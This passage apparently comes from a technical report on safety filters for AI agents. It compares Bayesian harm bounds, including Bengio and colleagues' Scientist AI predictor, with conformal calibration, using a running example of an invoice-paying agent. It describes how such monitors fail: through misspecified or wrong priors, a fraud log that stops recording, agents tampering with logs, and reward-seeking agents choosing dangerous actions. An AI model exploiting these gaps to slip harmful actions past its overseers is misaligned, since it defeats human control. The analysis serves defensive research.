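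Even the cheating filter had many explosions under a 10% limit, because the limit applies to each step. Over 25 steps, a 10% risk per step gives a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

The game favours averaging because each episode draws its hidden list from the same uniform distribution that the filter uses as its prior. The averaged estimate is therefore exactly the share of such choices that would explode across episodes. The cautious bounds are meant for a truth that is unlikely under the prior, which the game never produces. The uniform prior also gives each theory a probability of only 1/1,024, so a guarantee with a δ of 5% needs a cutoff below 0.00005, and the theorem gives no guarantee for cutoffs above about 0.001.

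### Underestimates that a high success rate hid

In a separate test, an agent chose arms at random for 10,000 episodes, with no filter, and no episode ended early. Bengio and colleagues counted how often the highest prediction among plausible theories was at least the true chance of an explosion. At the larger cutoffs, this happened much more often than the theorem guarantees, but the high overall rate came from the less dangerous arms. For arms with a true risk of 50%, the highest prediction at large cutoffs was usually too low.

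The filter can easily overestimate the risk of a safe arm, because nearly any mistaken theory predicts too much harm. For a very dangerous arm, few theories predict more harm than the truth, and with a cutoff near 1 the filter uses only the leading theory. Suppose 95% of choices are fairly safe and the filter never underestimates their risk, but it underestimates the risk of the other 5% of choices 70% of the time. Its overall success rate is then 96.5%, even though it underestimates the risk of most of the dangerous choices, which are the ones the company needs it for.

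The test is less demanding than real use because its choices are random, and an agent that seeks reward would pick the dangerous arms more often. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers every action at once when the cutoff is low enough. At higher cutoffs, an operator testing such a filter should measure underestimates separately for the most dangerous actions.

### A later filter that returns to the average

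Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose a filter around a single predictor trained to approximate the posterior probability of statements in ordinary language. The filter compares the predicted chance of harm with and without releasing an output, rather than searching for the most alarming plausible theory. It withholds the output if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm (the logarithm of the chance of harm divided by the chance of no harm) by at least a set threshold. The designer sets the threshold low enough to leave a margin for errors in the predictor.

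Such a filter measures the harm that an action adds, so fraud that would have happened anyway doesn't count against a payment. But a threshold on log-odds limits the relative increase in the odds of harm. If paying the invoice raises the risk from 0.1% to 0.87%, the odds grow by a factor of 8.8. A rise from 1 to 8.8 in a million changes the log-odds by the same amount, so the filter must treat the two actions alike. The comparison also assumes that withholding is the safer option, and for an agent the paper calls for a cautious default action instead.

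As with the per-action budgets described earlier, a limit on each action doesn't limit the harm of a whole run. The 2026 paper sets a separate limit for the full deployment, but its safety argument assumes that a filter with the exact posterior would meet that limit. For a run of limited length, the paper suggests dividing the deployment limit among the actions. That would require a proven relation between each action's added risk and the risk of the whole run, which the paper leaves to the designers of a concrete system.

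## What the Bayesian bounds assume about priors and models

The strong Bayesian bound does not assume exchangeability, and it covers every action at every moment. But to use it, the company needs a list of theories that includes the true one, a prior over that list, a way to compute the posterior, and records that show when harm occurred. Even with all of these, the filter may block so many actions that the agent is of little use.

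### When the true theory is missing

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a forum critique of the harm bounds, argues that the guarantee depends on the true theory having a positive prior probability, and that nobody can check this independently. To check it, the company would have to show that its model of the world is adequate wherever harm is at stake. According to the critique, this is the same as the original safety problem.

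Bengio and colleagues note that if the true theory is not on the list and the data are independent, the posterior generally settles on the least wrong theories, meaning those with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. This result goes back to Robert Berk in the 1960s. But the theory that fits the data best overall may be badly wrong about harm. Suppose the company records whether each invoice arrived late and whether paying it did harm, and the two are unrelated.

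| | Late invoices | Harmful payments |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | 30% | 2% |
| Theory A | 30% | 0.2% |
| Theory B | 50% | 2% |

The divergence from reality is 0.028 per payment for theory A and 0.082 for theory B. After 1,000 payments, the odds in favour of A are typically around 10²³ to 1. About 20 of those payments were harmful, ten times as many as A predicts, but A's better fit on late invoices outweighs this. A filter with a posterior cutoff of 0.0005 then excludes B. Its bound on the probability of harm is therefore A's 0.2%, so it allows every payment under a 1% limit.

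The posterior may also never settle. Bengio and colleagues give an example with two theories that are wrong by the same amount in opposite directions. Suppose half of all invoices arrive in the morning, but one theory predicts 60% and the other 40%. The log-odds between them then follow a random walk. After 10,000 invoices, a filter with the same cutoff has about an 85% chance of using only one of the two theories, and which one it uses keeps changing. If the theories disagree about fraud, the filter's assessment of fraud changes whenever it switches between them.

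The company can detect the error in the late-invoice example without knowing the true theory, because 20 harmful payments are far too many if theory A is right. A betting alarm like the one described earlier would soon sound. The check works only for harm that happens often enough to be counted, so it can't show that a theory is wrong about a disaster that has never occurred.

In their 2026 paper on the AI predictor, Bengio and colleagues defend the premise by making the list enormous. It contains causal models of any length, written in ordinary language, mathematics or computer code, so it should cover every known scientific model. But the prior shrinks exponentially with length, so the guarantee requires a very low cutoff if the true theory is long. If the theory takes 100 bits to write down, about a dozen characters of text, its prior is roughly 10⁻³⁰. With a δ of 5%, the cutoff would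 have to be below 4 × 10⁻³².

The critique also says that the bound has no approximately correct fallback. That is true of the theorem as stated, but the proof can be extended a little. Suppose a theory *h*′ on the list gives every possible record of up to *T* observations at least *c* times its real probability. Ville's inequality then implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$P(h' \mid D_t) \ge c\,\delta\,P(h') \quad \text{for all } t \le T.$$

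A filter with a cutoff below *c* δ *P*(*h*′) therefore keeps this nearly true theory in its calculation, and the filter's bound is at least as high as the harm that *h*′ predicts. This protection weakens as observations accumulate, because *c* shrinks. If *h*′ understates the probability of each observation by at most a thousandth, *c* is 0.37 for 1,000 observations but only 0.00005 for 10,000.

A tempered posterior slows this decay by raising the probability of the data to a power η below 1 before applying Bayes' rule. Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen proposed such a remedy after finding that, in simple regression problems with a wrong assumption about the noise, the posterior can favour worse and worse models as data accumulate. In the inequality above, tempering replaces *c* with *c* to the power η. If η is 0.1, the factor for 10,000 observations is again 0.37.

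In the late-invoice example, the same tempering typically leaves theory B with about 0.4% of the posterior after 1,000 payments, so the filter still consults it and blocks the payments. By 10,000 payments, theory B has almost certainly fallen below the cutoff, so tempering only delays the mistake. Tempering also makes the filter ten times slower to discard theories that wrongly predict harm.

### Countable lists and estimated posteriors

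The list of theories must also be countable. If a harm rate can be any number between 0 and 1, a smooth prior gives each exact value a probability of zero, so no positive cutoff is low enough. Restricting the list to computer programs solves this, because programs can be numbered. Rounding rates to the nearest 0.1% also solves it, but splits the prior among 1,001 values, and the true rate probably lies between two of them.

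For continuous families with a fixed number of parameters, the posterior concentrates around the truth under standard smoothness conditions. Persi Diaconis and David Freedman showed in 1986 that in infinitely many dimensions, the posterior may fail to concentrate around the truth even if the prior gives weight to every neighbourhood of it.

No computer can work through all programs, so a practical filter would have to estimate the posterior. LawZero, an organisation that develops Bengio's "Scientist AI", plans to train a neural network for this. If the filter uses an average over theories, it is simple to allow for the network's errors. If each estimate is within 0.3 percentage points of the exact average, a company with a 1% limit can block every action with an estimate above 0.7%. If the estimates can be off by a full point, the company has to block every action.

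Bengio and colleagues argue for a margin of this kind, but they assume without proof that the errors shrink with training. They do not establish how large the errors are for a given amount of computing. The assumption also exempts a small share of the questions that come up in deployment, which could include all of a filter's questions about rare, dangerous payments.

A filter that uses the highest prediction among plausible theories is much more sensitive to errors. Suppose that, in the earlier invoice example, the posterior of the thief theory has dropped to 0.06% and the cutoff is 0.05%. If the network estimates the posterior at 0.04%, the filter excludes the theory, and the filter's bound falls from 60% to 2%. If estimates can be too low by a factor of ten, the company can compensate by making the cutoff ten times lower. But if they can be off by 0.1 percentage points, no positive cutoff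 is safe.

In his seminar talk *Bayesian oracles and safety bounds*, Bengio asked whether training could create loopholes with an optimistic bias about harm. The 2026 paper's main theorem addresses a related worry, that training might produce a predictor that systematically underestimates harm. The theorem groups predictors that have about the same training loss. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and let *C* be the most by which training can multiply that share. The probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor is then at most *C* × *R*. If *R* is one in a million and *C* is 100, the bound is one in 10,000.

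Neither number can be computed in practice. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is tiny when a harm requires many coordinated errors. Their example is a chatbot that gradually damages the mental health of 100 users by sending each of them 100 dangerous replies. If a predictor had a 1% chance of wrongly approving each reply, independently of the others, the chance of approving all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

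This argument barely helps the payment company, because a single underestimate is enough for a thief to be paid. The paper excludes harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes. Its guarantee is also relative to the exact posterior, so it doesn't cover hazards that the posterior underestimates.

### How consistent current models are

A company could try using an existing language model as the estimator. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested whether seven such models give consistent probabilities. In one type of question, a model read an inspection log for a faulty machine and, in separate calls, estimated the probability of an event, the probability of each possible fault, and the probability of the event given each fault. The average of the last set of answers, weighted by the fault probabilities, should equal the first answer, just as weighting theories by their posteriors gives the average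 harm.

The table shows the average gap between the two answers and the average error of the direct answer, both in log-odds. Near 50%, a difference of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

| Model | Gap between the two answers | Error of the direct answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.73 |
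| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.50 |

The two most consistent models had average gaps of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points, both more than the payment company's 1% limit. But the true probabilities in the test were all between 10% and 90%, so the gap for rare harms may be quite different.

A consistent model can still be wrong. GPT-6.1 Sol's average error was four times its average gap, although some error was unavoidable because many questions described the evidence only in words. Within each model, errors tended to be larger when the gap was larger, so a filter could obtain the probability of harm in both ways and send the payment to a person if the answers differ.

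Asking a question again in different words and averaging the answers would help some models more than others. GLM's gaps mostly varied with the wording, while Gemini's often remained when the wording changed. DeepSeek was nearly exact on most questions but consistently wrong on a few, which an operator could easily miss in a small test.

None of these models was trained with LawZero's method. The 2026 paper sets out requirements for preparing the training data but gives no finished algorithm, and it leaves most of the empirical tests to future work. LawZero still says on its research page that it expects the Scientist AI to provide guardrails for agents.

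### Working with only part of a prior

Even with unlimited computing power, someone has to choose the prior. Safety engineers have the same problem with software that almost never fails, because there are too few failures for the data to outweigh the prior. In conservative Bayesian inference, assessors state only a few beliefs they can defend, and the method uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the least favourable conclusion.

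Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply this to find how many miles a self-driving car must drive without a fatality before its manufacturer can be 95% confident that it is at least as safe as a human driver. Human drivers in the United States had a fatal accident rate *p* of about 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013. Suppose the manufacturer aims for a rate ε that is 100 times lower and, before road testing, has confidence θ that it has succeeded. This confidence might come from its record with similar systems and from verifying a simple backup system that stops the car.

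If no fatality occurs, the worst prior puts the probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above *p*. This makes the safe cars no better than they have to be and the unsafe ones as hard as possible to detect. After *n* miles without a fatality, the confidence that the rate is at most *p* is

$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}.$$

Setting this to 95% gives the required distance.

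| Confidence before road testing that the target is met | Miles without a fatality |
|---|---|
| 90% | 69 million |
| 10% | 476 million |
| Classical test, which uses no prior | 275 million |

Regulators might use either the classical test or the Bayesian formula to approve a car, although the two give different kinds of confidence. With a strong initial belief, the Bayesian formula requires about 200 million fewer miles than the classical test. If the manufacturer were already 95% confident of meeting its target, the formula would require no driving, so the evidence for that belief needs as much scrutiny as the road test.

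Zhao and colleagues also assume that no car can have a fatality rate below 10⁻¹⁵ per mile. A single fatality changes the worst prior, which then puts the 90% belief at that minimum. A fatality is so unlikely at that rate that observing one is strong evidence against the belief. By their formula, the fatality raises the required distance from 69 million to about 1.6 billion miles. A uniform prior would require about 435 million. However far the car drives, these two beliefs can never justify a claim that it is safer than the target.

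The method can also carry evidence over to new conditions. Suppose the car has driven 69 million miles in one city without a fatality and then moves to another. If the manufacturer is certain that the car is at least as safe there, the car needs no more testing. With 99% confidence it needs another 19 million miles, and with 80% about 170 million. A very long clean record in the first city can increase the testing needed in the second, because it also supports the possibility that the first city was unusually safe.

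The same formula applies to the harm rate of a payment filter if harmful payments occur independently at a constant rate. Suppose the company is initially 90% confident that its filter lets harm through in at most 0.1% of payments. It then needs 83 payments without harm to be 95% confident that the rate is at most 1%, compared with 299 for the distribution-free certificate. If it is initially 10% confident, it needs 569.

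The worst-case prior depends on the quantity being estimated. The prior that is worst for confidence in a maximum failure rate is not the worst for the average failure rate, and Zhao and colleagues warn that using one in place of the other makes the result too optimistic. Salako (2025) derives the worst case for the probability that software will run without failure in future, in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*.

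These methods bound an overall failure rate, but the cautious Bayesian filter has to judge each action. It too could rely less on the prior. Its cutoff depends on the prior of the true theory, which nobody knows, but the limit on how far that theory's posterior can fall is relative to its own prior. The filter could therefore consult every theory whose posterior is still at least 5% of its prior. With 95% probability, this set always includes the true theory, however small its prior.

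The drawback is that far-fetched theories also remain in consideration until evidence counts against them. One theory might predict disaster from paying any supplier the company has not already paid. No past payment contradicts this theory, so the filter would block every payment to a new supplier. A filter can ignore such untested theories only if the prior gives them low probability.

### When the fraud log is wrong

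The fraud log supplies the posterior's evidence about harm, so the log's accuracy also matters. As the previous section described, a cautious filter can stop an agent from disabling the log because it uses a theory of real harm as well as a theory of recorded harm.

This protection can disappear after the log fails. Suppose 20% of payments to a certain group of suppliers are harmful, and the log stops recording fraud without warning. The real-harm theory gives each of these payments an 80% chance of producing no fraud record, while the recording theory gives it a 100% chance. If the two theories start with equal posteriors, the real-harm theory's posterior falls below a cutoff of 0.0005 after 35 such payments, and the filter stops using the only theory that is right about harm.

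The log can be wrong without any tampering. A supplier may not report a missing payment for two months, or an accountant may overlook a duplicate. To allow for this, a theory can treat the accountant's entry as evidence about harm instead of as harm itself. Bengio and colleagues plan to prepare their predictor's training data this way, so that the data would record that somebody made a claim and the predictor would estimate separately whether the claim is true.

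But more log entries can't show how much fraud the log misses. Suppose one theory predicts that 1% of payments are harmful and the log catches them all, and another that 2% are harmful and the log catches half. Both predict that the log will record fraud for 1% of payments, so new entries never change the theories' relative probabilities. A cautious filter uses the 2% figure. To tell the theories apart, the company needs a more thorough audit of randomly chosen payments. One harmful payment missing from the log refutes the first theory. If the second theory is right, 1% of payments are harmful and unlogged, so the company will have to audit about 100 payments on average to find one.

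Blocked actions cause a further problem because their outcomes never occur. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a car's monitor, which either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. If the monitor brakes and no accident follows, braking may or may not have been necessary. Analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without the intervention, often with a simulation that may be wrong. The paper's model assumes the resulting labels are correct.

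The level of detail in the records also matters. In one of the paper's examples, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions, including two false alarms and two missed dangers. A coarser log might show four errors without their types. Salako and Muhammad find that even deliberately conservative use of such coarse data can make a monitor look much safer than it is. A payment company should therefore record whether each mistake blocked a good payment or let a harmful one through.

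### Keeping the agent useful

A very low cutoff protects against the true theory having a tiny prior, but it also makes the filter consult many false theories. One way to construct such a theory is to add an exception to the leading theory, such as "the next payment to this supplier will cause a disaster". If the exception takes 20 more bits to write down, the new theory's posterior is about a millionth of the leading theory's, and that ratio stays the same until someone makes the payment. With the cutoff of 4 × 10⁻³² from the 100-bit example, the filter would consult theories with exceptions of up to about 104 bits, which is probably enough to predict disaster for almost any action.

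A period of observation can justify a higher cutoff if the true theory gains posterior weight, but it does less to rule out exceptions for actions that nobody takes.

The idea of a mentor, which Bengio and colleagues suggest as a remedy, comes from Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). The paper describes an agent that plans for the worst case among a set of plausible theories and sometimes lets a mentor act instead. Cohen and Hutter prove, under assumptions about the agent's theories, that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, while the chance that it hands over control falls to zero.

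For the payment company, the mentor could be an accountant who handles some of the invoices that the filter blocks. In the earlier invoice example, the thief theory starts with a posterior of 1%, and under it each payment has a 60% chance of doing harm. If the accountant makes four such payments without harm, the theory's posterior falls below a cutoff of 0.0005. Under the clerk theory, each payment has only a 2% chance of doing harm, so that theory falls below the cutoff only after 276 harmless payments. Until then, a filter with a 1% limit keeps blocking these invoices.

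The accountant's payments also differ slightly from the agent's. If the accountant phones each supplier before paying, a harmless outcome may show only that payments are safe after a phone call. A theory in which the agent's unchecked payments are dangerous predicts the same outcomes, so those outcomes are no evidence against it. The calls help if the supplier confirms the new account, and the company could have the agent do the same check.

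## Where the two approaches agree and where they part

Suppose that *k* of the company's *n* labelled payments are harmful and score below a fixed threshold. Calibration and the Bayesian bounds then give almost the same answer for the filter's true harm rate, although they start from very different premises.

A Bayesian company with no opinion beforehand treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After seeing the data, its belief follows a Beta(*k* + 1, *n* − *k* + 1) distribution, from a standard family for unknown proportions. The distribution-free methods lead to Beta(*k* + 1, *n* − *k*), which differs by a single harmless payment. Its mean is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1), the number that conformal risk control compares with the budget. Its 95% point is the exact binomial bound from earlier, also known as the Clopper–Pearson bound, because

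$$P\big(\mathrm{Beta}(k+1,\,n-k) > p\big) = P\big(\mathrm{Bin}(n,p)\le k\big).$$

This holds because, when *n* points fall at random between 0 and 1, the (*k* + 1)th smallest has the Beta distribution on the left, and that point lies above *p* exactly when at most *k* points lie below *p*.

The table compares the two for 999 payments and a 1% budget.

| Harmful calibration payments that pass | Chance that the harm rate exceeds 1%, distribution-free | The same, with a uniform prior |
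|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| 5 | 6.7% | 6.6% |
| 9 | 45.9% | 45.7% |

Both approaches therefore allow 4 harmful payments at 95% confidence, and 9 if only the mean has to stay within 1%. But their percentages mean different things. In the first row, the distribution-free 2.9% is the share of calibration sets that would give an over-budget filter under a limit of 4, while the Bayesian 2.9% is the probability that the company's own filter is over budget.

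### Conformal prediction as Bayesian quadrature

*Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature* (Snell and Griffiths, 2025) extends the Bayesian reading to graded losses, such as the amount of money lost. If you line up all possible losses from smallest to largest, the average loss is the area under the resulting curve. Bayesian quadrature estimates such an area from a few points on the curve and quantifies the uncertainty in the estimate. Here the points are the calibration losses, but the company doesn't know how far along the curve each one lies. For example, it knows that one payment lost €400, but not what share of payments lose less.

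The unknown positions cut the line from 0 to 1 into *n* + 1 gaps. If the losses are independent draws from one continuous distribution, the sizes of the gaps follow a Dirichlet(1, …, 1) distribution, whatever the losses look like. Under this distribution, every way of dividing the line is equally likely. The loss within a gap is at most the value at its upper end, and in the last gap it is at most the largest possible loss *B*. The average loss is therefore at most

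$$L^{+} = \sum_{i=1}^{n+1} U_i\,\ell_{(i)}, \qquad \ell_{(n+1)} = B,$$

where *U*ᵢ is the size of gap *i* and ℓ₍ᵢ₎ is the *i*th smallest loss.

Suppose three calibration payments lost €0, €100 and €400, and no payment can lose more than €1,000. Each gap averages a quarter of the line, so *L*⁺ averages €375. Conformal risk control would compare this average with the budget. But the gaps vary, and if they are 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4, *L*⁺ is €510. *L*⁺ is at most €700 in 95% of random draws, and Snell and Griffiths use this kind of quantile as their bound. For yes/no harm, *L*⁺ has exactly the Beta(*k* + 1, *n* − *k*) distribution, so their rule again gives a limit of 4.

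The claim that the bound holds for every prior is too strong if "prior" has its usual meaning. Suppose a company is 99.99% sure that half of all payments are harmful, treats all other rates as equally likely, and then sees ten harmless payments. By Bayes' rule it should still be 99% sure that the rate is one half, yet *L*⁺ gives a 95% probability to rates below 26%. The derivation keeps the same distribution for the gaps after the losses are known, so the prior can only fill in the curve between the observed points. The rule is still safe for yes/no harm, because it coincides with the binomial bound. For graded losses, the theorem doesn't show that 95% of calibration sets give a safe threshold, so the case for the rule's safety depends more on the experiments.

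In a simulation with only 10 calibration cases and a 40% risk limit, conformal risk control exceeded the limit in 20.92% of 10,000 trials. The new rule exceeded it in 0.11%, far below its 5% target, so it was much more conservative than necessary with so little data. Its average risk was 17.6%, compared with 33.6% for conformal risk control.

The second experiment labelled the objects in photographs, with 1,000 calibration images and a limit on the share of objects missed.

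| Rule | Trials over the limit | Labels per image |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal risk control | 43.76% | 2.93 |
| Risk-controlling prediction sets, with Hoeffding's bound | 0.0% | 3.57 |
| Snell and Griffiths | 5.11% | 3.04 |

The new rule came close to its target and needed few extra labels. The comparison with the middle row is less impressive than it looks, because Hoeffding's bound is much looser than the ones Bates and colleagues recommend.

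### Carrying the posterior over to shifted data

If deployment differs from calibration, new cases no longer fall into the gaps as the Dirichlet distribution predicts. Lou and Luo (2026), in *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction*, therefore start from the calibration distribution itself. They give each calibration case a random weight and multiply it by the case's likelihood ratio *w*ᵢ:

$$\tilde V_i = \frac{w_i E_i}{\sum_j w_j E_j},$$

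where the *E*ᵢ are independent exponential variables with mean 1. They then add a term for the new case at its worst-case loss. If all the ratios are equal, this is Snell and Griffiths's method again.

In the earlier example, where payments rose from a tenth of an agent's actions to half, the weighted average rule lets one harmful calibration payment pass. Lou and Luo's rule at 95% lets none pass, which lowers the chance that the true rate exceeds 1% from about 27% to about 2.7%.

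The table shows how often each of four rules exceeded its target error rate of 10% on shifted data. Rules that needed the ratios used estimates of them. The rules designed to limit how often the error rate exceeds 10% had a target of 5% for that frequency.

| Rule | Simulated regression | Wealth from satellite images, new countries | Clothing images, shifted towards hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|
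| Unweighted posterior (Snell and Griffiths) | 92.3% | 29.0% | 100% |
| Unweighted confidence bound | 85.2% | 26.4% | 100% |
| Weighted average rule | 42.8% | 18.7% | 45.0% |
| Weighted posterior (Lou and Luo) | 5.0% | 1.6% | 6.5% |

More data doesn't correct a posterior that doesn't account for the shift. In a further simulation, the unweighted posterior failed in 28% of trials with 10 calibration cases and in all trials with 250, because the extra cases narrowed the posterior around an estimate for the wrong distribution. With 10 cases, the weighted rule could not certify any threshold in 93% of trials.

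The weighted posterior takes the estimated ratios as given. When Lou and Luo estimated them for the clothing images from less informative inputs, the failure rate rose from 6.5% to 28.0%. The effective sample size stayed near 80% of the calibration set, so checking it would not have revealed the problem. Even with the exact ratios, 6.7% of trials failed in the simulated regression, which is more than chance would explain. So once the data have shifted, a 95% posterior probability no longer quite corresponds to a 95% success rate across trials.

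Lou and Luo also prove a bound that doesn't rely on the posterior. It adds allowances for sampling error, errors in the ratios and changes in the chance of harm. Errors in the ratios count only to the extent that risk differs between cases, as it does between payments and emails in the payment example. In that example, the sampling term alone is roughly 5 percentage points, even in its sharper version, which is too much for a 1% budget.

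### What an informative prior gains and risks

The close agreement at the start of this section depended on a prior with almost no information. Suppose instead that the detector's vendor recommends a threshold and the company, based on its experience elsewhere, expects a harm rate of about 0.2%. The company expresses this as a Beta(2, 998) prior, which carries about as much weight as 1,000 payments and puts the probability of a rate above 1% at only 0.05%.

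The company then checks 999 payments and approves the threshold if it is at least 95% sure that the rate is at most 1%. With this prior, it can approve the threshold with up to 11 harmful payments among the 999, instead of 4.

| True harm rate at the threshold | Approved with a limit of 4 | Approved with a limit of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 44% | 99% |
| Just over 1% | 3% | 70% |
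| 1.5% | 0.1% | 18% |

If the prior is right, the company gains a lot because it approves a good threshold with a rate of 0.5% almost every time instead of less than half the time. Among thresholds whose true rates follow the prior, at least 95% of those it approves are within budget. But if this vendor's detector is unusually bad, the company's "95%" procedure approves a threshold just over the limit 70% of the time.

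Similar failures occur with real data. Wu, Lohmanova and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Conformal Prediction via Decision-Theoretic Threshold Selection*, used intervals meant to contain 80% of outcomes to predict the progression of diabetes in 442 patients. With a reasonable prior, the Bayesian intervals contained 78.5%. With a prior that assumed almost no noise, they contained 49.2% and were little more than half as wide. After conformal calibration, the same wrong prior gave intervals that contained 80.0%.

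The paper's second example is weaker evidence. On a breast cancer dataset, uncalibrated Bayesian sets contained the right diagnosis 98.9% of the time against an 80% target, and the paper calls them unreliable. But the sets held barely more than one diagnosis on average, so their high coverage came from accurate predictions. The calibrated methods reached 80% partly by giving no diagnosis in some cases. A filter only needs an upper limit on harm, so it has no reason to give up accuracy this way.

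In *The Interplay between Bayesian Inference and Conformal Prediction*, Deliu and Liseo (2025) varied the prior in simulations of simple counts. Bayesian intervals met their 90% target with a weak prior but fell short with strong, wrong priors. Calibrated intervals stayed above the target throughout and were narrowest when the prior agreed with the data.

### Why a distribution-free filter can't vouch for each action

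A company might want the 1% limit to hold for each payment separately, without trusting any prior. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) restates a result of Vladimir Vovk and of Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman that rules this out for prediction intervals. An interval guaranteed to contain the outcome with a fixed probability in every individual case, under every distribution, has infinite expected length at almost every case that has zero probability of recurring exactly.

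The same reasoning applies to a filter. Suppose that in one world no payment ever does harm, and a filter lets some payment *x* run with probability *r*. A second world is the same except that *x* and payments extremely similar to it, which make up one in a billion, always do harm. A calibration set of 999 payments has about a one in a million chance of containing any of these harmful payments, so the filter sees practically the same data in both worlds and lets *x* run with practically the same probability. In the second world, that is also the probability that *x* runs and does harm, so *r* can be at most 1%, plus about one in a million for the chance that the calibration data differ. This extra amount shrinks to zero as the harmful group is made rarer.

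This holds for almost every payment. The filter must block at least 99% of payments even when all of them are harmless. It could do as well by ignoring the data and allowing each payment with 1% probability.

The company might settle for a reliable estimate of each payment's risk. In *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, Barber (2020) considers intervals that must contain the probability of a yes/no outcome at a stated rate, but only on average over cases. If no exact case recurs, any such interval must also contain the outcome itself, 0 or 1, at least that often.

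Suppose the company wants its filter to give an upper limit on each payment's risk that is correct 99% of the time. A harmful payment has an outcome of 1, so only a limit of 100% contains it. Harmful payments with a lower limit can therefore make up at most 1% of all payments. If every payment has a true risk of 5%, the company can give a limit below 100% to at most a fifth of payments and has to report 100% for the rest.

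If payments never repeat, no amount of data can distinguish a world where each payment has a 5% risk of doing harm from one where a random 5% of payments are certain to do harm and the rest are certain not to. A valid method has to allow for both possibilities.

A Bayesian filter avoids this problem because its theories connect the new payment, *x*, to past ones. As the previous section described, past records can't count against a theory that makes an exception for *x* alone, but if that theory's prior is low enough, it adds almost nothing to an average over theories. The data show that similar payments were safe, but the assumption that *x* behaves like them comes from the prior.

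### What guarantees for groups recover

A guarantee for groups of payments is stronger than one for the average payment but weaker than one for every single payment. Suppose the company wants a harm rate of at most 1% in every group that makes up at least a tenth of payments, however the group is defined. As with the rare fields described earlier, it can achieve this by cutting the overall harm budget in proportion, here to 0.1%. For prediction intervals, Barber and colleagues prove that no method that must cover all groups of a given size can do substantially better than this crude one.

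The company can do much better if it names a few groups in advance, such as new suppliers and changed bank accounts, and calibrates each one separately, as with the budgets for different kinds of argument described earlier. If groups overlap, it can follow the idea behind Barber and colleagues' method for intervals and use the strictest setting among the groups a case belongs to.

The more flexible the collection of groups, the more data it needs. Barber and colleagues measure flexibility by the VC dimension, the largest number of points from which the groups can pick out every possible subset. Suppose each payment is described by five numbers and the groups are all sets of payments within some distance of a centre. The VC dimension is then 6. For groups that make up at least a tenth of payments, their intervals are nearly as good as ones based on the true distribution if the VC dimension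 is well below

$$\frac{0.1\,n}{(\log n)^2},$$

up to a constant. This is about 2 for 999 payments and 75 for 100,000. But if a neural network turns each invoice into a list of 2,000 numbers, the VC dimension is 2,001, and with 999 payments a guarantee for all such neighbourhoods is again no better than the crude approach.

Another method guarantees coverage across a chosen class of shifts by setting a new threshold for each case. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that this method requires precise knowledge of the shifts to expect, and found that the method's prediction sets were much larger than optimal.

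### A Bayesian score with a conformal threshold

The company can also combine the two approaches by using the Bayesian estimate of harm as its risk score *s* and calibration to choose the threshold τ. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* calls the equivalent for prediction sets "conformalizing Bayes".

The marginal guarantee holds for any prior, because conformal risk control works with any score. The 95% guarantee also holds for any prior if the filter uses the binomial limit of 4 instead of 9 and the payments are independent draws. Calibration uses only the order of the scores, so if the model underestimates every risk by a factor of ten, the threshold falls by the same factor and the same payments go through.

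A good prior makes the filter more useful. For a given total of expected harm, a filter allows the most payments by approving the least risky first, so it blocks fewer when it ranks their risk more accurately. Deliu and Liseo describe a similar result by Peter Hoff for prediction sets. Under certain conditions, a Bayesian score gives the smallest expected set size, averaged over the prior, of any method with at least the same coverage. A wrong prior then makes the filter block more useful work, but expected harm stays within the budget.

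Calibrating the threshold to an average rate of harm removes the limit on each payment's risk. Suppose 95% of payments have a 0.1% risk of harm and the other 5% have a 15% risk. If all of them run, about 0.85% cause harm, so a threshold calibrated to a 1% average will usually let the risky ones through, even if the filter scores their risk accurately at 15%.

The company can keep both protections by letting a payment run only if its score is below both the calibrated threshold and a fixed limit of 1%. Adding the fixed limit can only remove harm, so the marginal guarantee still holds. In the example, the limit blocks the 5% of payments with a risk of 15%. If the model instead gives frauds scores of 0.2%, the fixed limit misses them, but calibration lowers the threshold until at most 9 harmful payments in the record can pass. The protection the fixed limit gives on each payment still depends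 on the model. If the score is an average over theories, that protection is only as good as the prior. If the score is the highest estimate among plausible theories, the bound from the earlier section applies if its premises hold.

As with any detector, the company has to fit the model on data separate from the calibration set. It also has to recalibrate if the model keeps learning after deployment, although learning from each outcome is one attraction of the Bayesian approach.

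One method uses all the data for both fitting and calibration. It adds the new case to the record with each possible outcome in turn and recomputes the scores, treating old and new cases alike. *Conformal Bayesian Computation* (2021), by Edwin Fong and Chris Holmes, avoids the slow step of refitting the model each time by drawing parameter values from the posterior once and reweighting them by how well each predicts the outcome being tried. In Wu and colleagues' diabetes test, this took about 7.8 seconds, compared with 1.2 seconds for their own method, which kept separate calibration data.

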